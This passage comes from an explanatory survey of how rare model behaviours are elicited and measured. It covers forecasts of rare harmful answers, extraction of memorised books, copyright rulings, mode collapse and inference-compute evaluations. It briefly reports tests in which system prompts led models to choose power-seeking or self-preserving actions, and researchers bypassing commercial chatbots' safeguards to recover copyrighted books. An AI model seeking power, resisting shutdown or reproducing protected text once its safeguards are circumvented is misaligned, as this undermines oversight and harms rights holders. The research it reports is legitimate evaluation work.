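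If some tested requests already have elicitation probabilities above the level that matters, the calculation is simple. Let F be the share of requests at or below that level. The probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues used this formula with 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than predicting new requests, because paraphrases of the same request could appear in both groups.

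The formula fails if no tested request exceeds the level, because F is then 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of requests. Jones and colleagues deal with this by extending the trend among the highest values. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives conditions under which the share of requests above a high score falls exponentially. Writing S(ψ) for that share,

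log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the highest score should be near the level that a share 1/n of requests exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Under this formula, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by the same factor.

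For example, suppose 1% of tested requests have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so −log p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Requests | −log p | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
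| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such requests would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that a million requests would include one with about a 1 in 15 chance of getting a bad answer each time it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which requires no sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast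 the highest probability among 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is not safe enough.

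Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each request at least 100 times and each answer was checked for a key term. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also asked how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability across prompts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no tested prompt has made the model more likely than not to choose such an action. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for Jones and colleagues' forecasts and 18 for the simpler method.

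The probability that at least one request produces the behaviour can be high even if no single request is likely to produce it, because small chances add up across requests as they do over repeated attempts. Forecasts of this combined risk, made from 1,000 requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these forecasts assume that the requests that trigger the behaviour follow the same trend as the ones tested. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the behaviour, and all other requests are harmless. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the risk. A deployment with 90,000 requests would have an 83% chance of including the phrase at least once. Attackers make the problem worse by changing their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues checked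 their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, far less than the increase from a few thousand test requests to billions of real ones.

### How many samples are enough?

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that measured failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This is compatible with some behaviour appearing only after thousands of samples, because Broadwater averaged over many prompts and studied failures that were mostly fairly common. Fifty samples for each of 90 prompts make 4,500 answers. If 5% are failures, the tester sees about 225, enough to measure the average failure rate for those prompts to within about 7% of its value.

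Such averages can reveal large differences between models. With three samples per prompt, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly the same safety score, at 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 samples per prompt, Broadwater estimated failure rates of 19.5% for Gemma 3N and 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. Once the averages have settled, the definition of a failure can matter far more than additional samples. These rates include incoherent answers and answers that avoid a harmful request without clearly refusing it. When only harmful answers were counted, the rates were 5.4% and 1.3%, and the ratio between them rose from 2.5 to more than four.

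An estimate of the average failure rate stabilises after far fewer samples than an estimate of rare failures, because common failures determine the average. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts adds almost nothing to an average of 5%, but it would produce about 100 failures if people sent it a million times. Broadwater suggests that testers stop sampling when the estimate stabilises. For a rare failure, the estimate usually stays at zero from the beginning, so a tester who followed this rule would usually stop before seeing the failure.

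Broadwater does not claim that 50 samples are enough to find rare failures. If 50 samples from one prompt contain no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 6% for that prompt, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a failure.

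## Can a model reproduce a text that it almost never recites?

A tester can calculate the exact probability that sampling from a model would produce a known text, such as a paragraph from a novel. The tester runs the text through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This works even if the model would almost never produce the text.

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding recites the passage every time, because the right token is always the most probable one. Ordinary sampling picks the right token 50 times in a row with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so it takes about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once. If each token has only one alternative, with a probability of 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the right token to 0.988 and that of the whole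 passage to 54%.

### From a yes-or-no test to a number of attempts

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if someone can reconstruct the passage from the model. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage, decodes greedily and records only whether the output matches the next 50 tokens exactly.

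Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with a test that states a number of attempts, n, and a probability, p. A passage counts as extractable if n independent attempts have at least probability p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives

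n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In one of their examples, Pythia 12B, a small open model, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a continuation but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token and never got back to the original text. The older test records this as a failure, even though sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation on each attempt, and so a 95% chance of producing it at least once in 17 attempts.

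Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are in the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With no limit on attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These maximums include passages that would take an impractical number of attempts to extract, but the rate for Pythia 2.8B was still 4.4% when the test required a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts. On emails outside the training data, the rate on the same test was only 0.3%, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the increase.

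The greedy rate can also overstate what users will see. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to have an even chance of extracting as many passages as greedy decoding did. The choice of test can also change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model with the same training data, but when Hayes and colleagues used sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has since applied the measure to models that don't generate text from left to right.

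### Measuring a whole book

An average over random passages reveals little about any particular book, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 200 books one at a time in 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

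For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 with exactly the next 50. They then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these windows. They counted a continuation as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable continuation.

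To check that 0.1% was strict enough, they ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In one of the novels, the most probable continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But coverage varied enormously, as the figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the much less famous *Sandman Slim* show:

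| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but 4% and 6% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

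The length of the prompt also affects how much text can be extracted. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt from the novel was lengthened from 50 to 800 tokens. A tester who stopped at the standard prompt length would have missed most of what the model could reproduce. Some stretches of other books, however, stayed below the extraction threshold at every prompt length.

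A model can have high coverage of a book and still be very unlikely to recite the whole book when sampled. A book of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. Even if the model had a 99% chance of reproducing each passage correctly, its chance of reproducing the whole book exactly would be about one in 500 million.

Cooper and colleagues got around this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and always returns the same result. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. The only other help was a chapter heading, which their program inserted whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most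 of the books they tested.

Exact matching also undercounts what a model can reproduce, because a copy with one changed word counts as a failure. A follow-up paper by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly, and chances of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two slightly different continuations, so the chance of an exact or near-exact copy is at least 35.8%.

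With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, so adding up the probability of every near-copy is impossible. Sampling takes about 100,000 draws to measure a near-copy rate of 0.1% reliably. The follow-up instead uses a form of beam search to find the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 draws, and the total can't exceed the true probability, because any near-copies the search misses would only add to it. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was over 85%.

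### Asking commercial models for a book

Outsiders can't see the token probabilities of most commercial models, so they can't make these calculations and have to count the text the models produce instead. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting books from production language models*, using four chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in August and September 2025. They first tested whether a model would continue a short passage from the opening of a book. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked the model to carry on, without giving it any more of the book. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, in order and in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

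The amount of text recovered ranged from part of a first chapter to almost a whole book. Two of the models continued the opening when simply asked, while the other two did so only after the team bypassed their safeguards. One model produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less.

These figures are mostly the best results for each model and book, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the four companies. The team chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so an average book would probably yield less. The results show how much of a book someone could recover by trying, but not how often ordinary users receive passages from one.

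### Does the model contain the text?

If a model can be made to output a book, whether the model contains that book is now a legal question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain what depends on the answer. If the model itself is a copy of the book, creating or downloading the model may infringe copyright even if nobody asks for the book. If the model only has information from which the right prompt can assemble the text, the output may be an infringing copy but the model probably isn't.

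Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a work if one can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from the model. Memorisation happens during training, and a prompt only reveals it. They conclude that a model is, under copyright law, a copy of whatever it has memorised. They leave open whether such a copy is lawful, since American fair use doctrine permits some copying.

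Their essay responds to a view that OpenAI expressed after *The New York Times* sued it. The newspaper had shown ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles, and OpenAI called this misuse and said it was not typical of its users. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that a toothpick also contains every *Times* article, if you measure it precisely enough and translate the measurement into English the right way.

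The toothpick comparison fails because the article would have to come from the instructions for reading the toothpick. The first few words of *Harry Potter* don't contain the rest of the novel, so the text that Llama 3.1 70B produced must have come from its weights. The tests on books published after training also show that a 50-token prompt is not enough for a model to produce the next 50 tokens of a book it has never seen.

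Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, make a better case for the other side. They accept that a model encodes information about its training data but deny that extracting a text proves the model holds a copy in the legal sense. Extraction also depends on the user's intentions, effort and prior knowledge. They point out that the prompts that produced the passages from *The Great Gatsby* were taken from the book itself. They argue that an encrypted file to which nobody has the key is not a copy, even though it contains all the information in the original, because nobody can read it. They want courts and researchers to judge outputs instead. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025) similarly recommends requiring plaintiffs to prove memorisation of specific works by showing an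 infringing output.

This reply works well against the sliding-window measurements. To recover a book that way, a user would already need half of it and might need 1,000 attempts per passage, with no way to tell which one was right. Cooper and colleagues make the same point in their 2025 study and say that a user who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing output should probably bear some of the responsibility. The reply is much weaker when a few opening words are enough to recover a whole novel.

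Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.) They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. It would also make a model's legal status depend on the elicitation methods available. If someone discovered a simple prompt that recovered a book, the model might begin to count as containing a copy, although its weights had not changed.

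In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court relied on the simplicity of the prompts when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. Asking for the chorus of a song was enough to produce it, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that comparing such outputs with the original lyrics convinced the court that the model had memorised them. The lyrics were too long and complex for coincidence, and GEMA did not have to identify where in the model they were, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court also refused to hold users responsible for the output, reasoning that OpenAI had created the risk by selecting the training data and designing the models, according to the law firm De Bandt.

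The High Court in London reached the opposite result that month in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, ruling that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy. But the two courts had different evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that Getty had neither alleged nor proved that Stability AI's model had memorised any of its copyrighted works, whereas GEMA could show that the model in its case output the lyrics.

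GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. According to the law firm CMS, Suno had argued that the outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court nevertheless found that the model contained reproductions of the songs and that relatively simple prompts brought them out. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

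The ruling against OpenAI was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). American courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. But Lemley and Cooper report that these courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised.

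## What do a model's usual outputs leave out?

Models can produce memorised books but rarely do. They can also give many good answers to an open-ended request, but they keep giving the same few. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" (*Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026). In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B named only 18 different shades in 100 answers to the request "Name a shade of blue". Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse".

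### How similar are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of pairs of embeddings, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

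Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 should not be judged against the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 only two to three times as often, a far smaller difference than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind*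 also says that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. A river also appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Time is an extreme case, however, because it produced less variety within each model's answers than any of the other 11 topics they tried.

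Nobody has shown that people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a crowd of human writers might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but dropped them, suspecting language models had written most of the answers.

### Why training narrows the answers

One likely cause is the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the effect to typicality bias, which means that the people who rate answers during this training tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality.

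Training can turn a slight preference into a near-monopoly. Suppose a base model has ten equally good answers to a request, each with a probability of 10%, and raters score one of them 0.1 points higher because it sounds familiar. Training that only maximised the average score would end with the model giving that answer every time. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, with a weight β. The best the model can then do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

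(original probability) × exp(score/β)

The familiar answer's share rises from 10% to 45% with β = 0.05 and to 94% with β = 0.02, although the raters' preference is equally slight in both cases.

The loss of variety also makes repeated attempts less useful. *PRISM* (2026) points out that repeated samples from such a model follow the same paths, so rare but better outputs are harder to find. It cites evidence that the loss comes partly from the training data and the model's weights, in which case changing the sampling settings can't fully restore the variety.

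### Three ways to ask for variety

A user who wants varied answers can send the same request many times, ask for a list in one reply, or ask for a list with a probability beside each answer. The last method is called verbalized sampling. The user might ask for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, then have a program pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling in 2025 to get around mode collapse without further training.

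Asking a model for a list produces more varied ideas than sampling separate answers, because the model writes each item based on the earlier ones and is unlikely to repeat them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of comparing time to a river and a 1% chance of using each of 20 other ideas. Ten independent answers will contain about three different ideas on average, compared with ten in a list of ten items without repeats.

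Liu, Xu and colleagues (*No Single Best Model for Diversity*, 2026) compared independent answers with lists, using 18 open-weight models and requests from real users. They collected 50 answers to each request, repeating the prompt when a list ended early. Their main measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the total for 50 distinct answers of the highest quality. The table shows the results for a model picked at random for each request.

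| What the prompt asked for | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All the answers the model could think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Lists doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality, and answers got worse further down a list. On another set of requests, answers in lists were about two-thirds shorter than answers given one at a time.

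Distinct answers can be low in quality. A tiny model, OLMo-2 1B, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 24.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its answers averaged 3.0 for quality, compared with 5.0 for Claude's. OLMo still scored slightly higher on diversity coverage, at 23.8% to 20.8%. Someone who plans to read every answer might reasonably prefer Claude's.

Liu and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling and found it did about as well as a plain list, or slightly worse. The table gives diversity coverage after 200 answers to each open-ended question, such as a request for a funny joke.

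| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, in the user's message | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Plain list, in the system prompt | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The prompt from the original proposal, shown in the last row, beat a plain request for a list in the same position by less than one percentage point. For GPT-4o, moving the plain request into the user's message made a much larger difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for several answers at once. The comparison measured only how many good answers the models listed, so it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities help in choosing among them.

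Rewording the request has less effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance.

Only independent answers to the user's own request show the model's default behaviour, including how often it repeats itself. In verbalized sampling, the model writes a probability for each answer, but these probabilities may not match how often it would give each answer by default.

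### Why more randomness adds errors

Raising the temperature, where the provider allows it, is a simpler way to seek variety, but it often produces nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain that at a typical step, the model gives most of the probability to one or a few valid tokens and much less to the other valid ones. Below them is a very long tail of mostly wrong tokens. Each wrong token is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that their total probability grows quickly as the temperature rises.

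Suppose one favourite token has a probability of 90%, nine other valid tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the last 1%. Raising the temperature changes the totals as follows:

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At a temperature of 2, the model picks one of the nine alternatives slightly less often than it did at 1.

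In this example, keeping only the top ten tokens would remove every error and lose nothing valid. Real models don't separate valid tokens from invalid ones so cleanly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took possible next tokens in a piece of writing, had the model complete the text after each one, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. In a story by Qwen3.5-35B, invalid tokens appeared near the top of the ranking, and valid ones still appeared far down a list of 80,000. A cutoff strict enough to keep out bad continuations therefore discards good ones too. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 1% of the valid texts.

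They also prove that temperature alone would limit variety even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. They define diversity as e^H/|V|, where |V| is the number of valid answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Using all valid answers equally gives a diversity of 1. If invalid answers make up at most a share ε of the output, then

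diversity ≤ e^(−c·m)

where m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice and c depends on ε. As ε approaches zero, c approaches ln 2, so each additional choice halves the limit. With ten choices, diversity can't exceed about one in 1,000. The proof assumes that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next, which the paper presents as a convenient approximation.

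Some tasks have a known set of valid answers, so the researchers could test the theory without a judge. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens above all others. A cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often with no errors. Standard cutoffs didn't achieve this because they were set without knowledge of that number. For random digits, even the cutoff based on the true number didn't recover full variety.

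The evidence on ordinary writing is weaker because it relies on a model's judgement of what makes sense, and the researchers tracked choices over at most three consecutive tokens. But the account explains why generating a list can work when raising the temperature doesn't. Raising the temperature flattens all the probabilities, which makes nonsense more likely. When "river" is already on a list, the model is less likely to repeat it but no more likely to produce nonsense.

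### A kind of solution missing from 300 answers

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, tested whether models' ordinary outputs leave out solutions without a cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote five stories and five pieces of practical advice about each of ten situations, such as a shortage of resources or a conflict between people. None of the 300 outputs contained a solution without a cause, which puts the rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

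Shigemura then asked the models directly for examples of such solutions, and they gave some in 75 of 90 attempts. The paper concludes that the models can produce this content but that their training suppresses it in ordinary use.

The first half of that conclusion is easy to accept, but the follow-up is weak support for the second. Shigemura had not registered it in advance and counted the results afterwards. The prompts asked for lists of examples, so they showed that the models could name a miracle, not that they could write a story resolved by one. A fairer test would have repeated the original story prompts with an added instruction to resolve the problem by a miracle.

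The zero may also be less surprising than it looks. Half of the 300 outputs were practical advice, where a miracle would be a bad answer. With only 150 stories, the true rate in stories could still be as high as about 2.5%. Shigemura was the only person who labelled the outputs, and counted ambiguous cases as having a cause. The study had no human stories or base-model outputs for comparison, so it can't show that training removed anything. Human writers given the same prompts might also rarely use miracles.

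### Producing an image and getting the one you want

With image models, a user may know exactly what to ask for and still not get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate a model's producibility, the range and quality of images it can generate, from its steerability, which is how well people can guide it to the image they want. They split the shortfall between the ideal image and the one a user ends up with into two parts:

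total shortfall = (ideal − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

The first part is called the producibility gap, and the second is called the steerability gap. The steerability gap is hard to measure because a tester rarely knows what users want or the best image the model could make for them. The study avoids this problem by having the model generate an image from a caption and then asking a person to reproduce that image with the same model. The model has already made the image, so the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall in the person's attempt is a failure of steering.

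The main experiment covered ten image models, including versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and 554 target images. Each participant saw a target without its caption and had five attempts at a prompt. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They were "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

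Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it. For the fifth prompt, the figure was 62%.

Much of the participants' improvement between attempts came by chance from drawing more samples. The researchers gave each participant's first prompt to a language model and asked for rewordings, without showing it the target or any generated image. When the model made as many attempts as the participants, its best rewordings achieved 52% of their improvement. With 20 rewordings, the best achieved 87%.

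A developer can make a model easier to steer by making it less capable. At the extreme, a model that could produce only one image would be perfectly steerable. Vafa and colleagues tested this with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by limiting its random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in each image. With fewer seeds, people came closer to their targets, but the model became worse at matching images from other models. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 and was no harder to steer.

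Giving users a better way to steer the model also helped. In a second experiment, with 500 people and an older version of Stable Diffusion, some participants chose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompts. When the researchers had trained the system to suggest useful variations, the final image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for rewriting, and the average improvement was more than twice as large. The model's weights had not changed, so it could already produce the images that users were getting closer to.

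Reproducing a particular picture is stricter than most real tasks. Someone who needs a drawing of a cat for a slide would accept many different cats, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often ordinary users are disappointed. But a smaller test with language models had similar results. People tried to get a model to write a particular headline without using its distinctive words, and raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the attempts.

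### Does a missing concept show that a model can't draw it?

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for things that image models draw too rarely. They had four older models generate images from the captions of 10,000 web images. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks an image's representation into separate features, to compare how strongly 32,000 visual concepts appeared in the real and generated images. Each concept got a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

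Concepts that scored below 0.1 included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds were among the concepts that appeared too often. All four models shared some gaps, but others were specific to one model. For example, a pan was missing from Kandinsky's output but appeared in that of the other three. Rare concepts tended to have larger gaps, so a shortage of training examples probably explains many of the gaps.

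The paper also describes some concepts as outside the models' abilities, but its comparison appears to use only one generated image per caption, which isn't enough to establish that. A model that drew a bird feeder in one out of 50 suitable images would look much the same as a model that never could. Web captions are also often vague or incomplete, so the caption may not have mentioned the missing object. The white documents are a stronger case, since the caption in the paper's example mentions the white background and all four models still failed to draw it. Even so, a handful of failures doesn't show whether the models rarely draw such a background or can't draw it at all.

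To show that a model can't draw a bird feeder, a tester would have to ask for one explicitly, many times and in many wordings. Even if every prompt failed, the steering experiments suggest that a different way of choosing images might yield one.

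## How much do longer attempts, retries and feedback add?

People using an image model see each picture before they write the next prompt. Similarly, a language model working as an agent can run its code, read the error message, change the program and submit it again without human help. This is sequential sampling, in which each output can build on earlier ones. How much it helps depends on the token budget and on what the model learns from its failures.

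In the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; specialist knowledge in many subjects) and HealthBench (medical advice, scored against criteria that doctors wrote). They also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

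### Three changes to the usual test

The study gave every model the same simple help:

1. **Larger token budgets.** Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting everything the model read and wrote.
2. **Summaries of earlier work.** When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns. A run could therefore continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once.
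3. **Repeated submission.** The model could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, a standard message invited it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. A run ended early if another language model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

Each model had five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, it received the message "Your answer has been saved" after every answer, right or wrong. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it was told how many points it had scored.

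### From runs to a curve

For each run i, let sᵢ be the best score of any answer in the run, and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the run reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of five runs solve a task, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and two never do. The curve stands at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

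This method uses one set of long runs to get a score for every smaller budget, but a model that knew it had only a million tokens might work differently. METR points out that these scores match those from runs actually given the smaller budget only if a model's behavior depends on what has happened so far in the run and not on what it expects to happen later. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, gives the same warning about its own curves. If models can hurry when they need to, these curves are too low at small budgets and exaggerate the benefit of large ones.

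### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budgets with those in published evaluations. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
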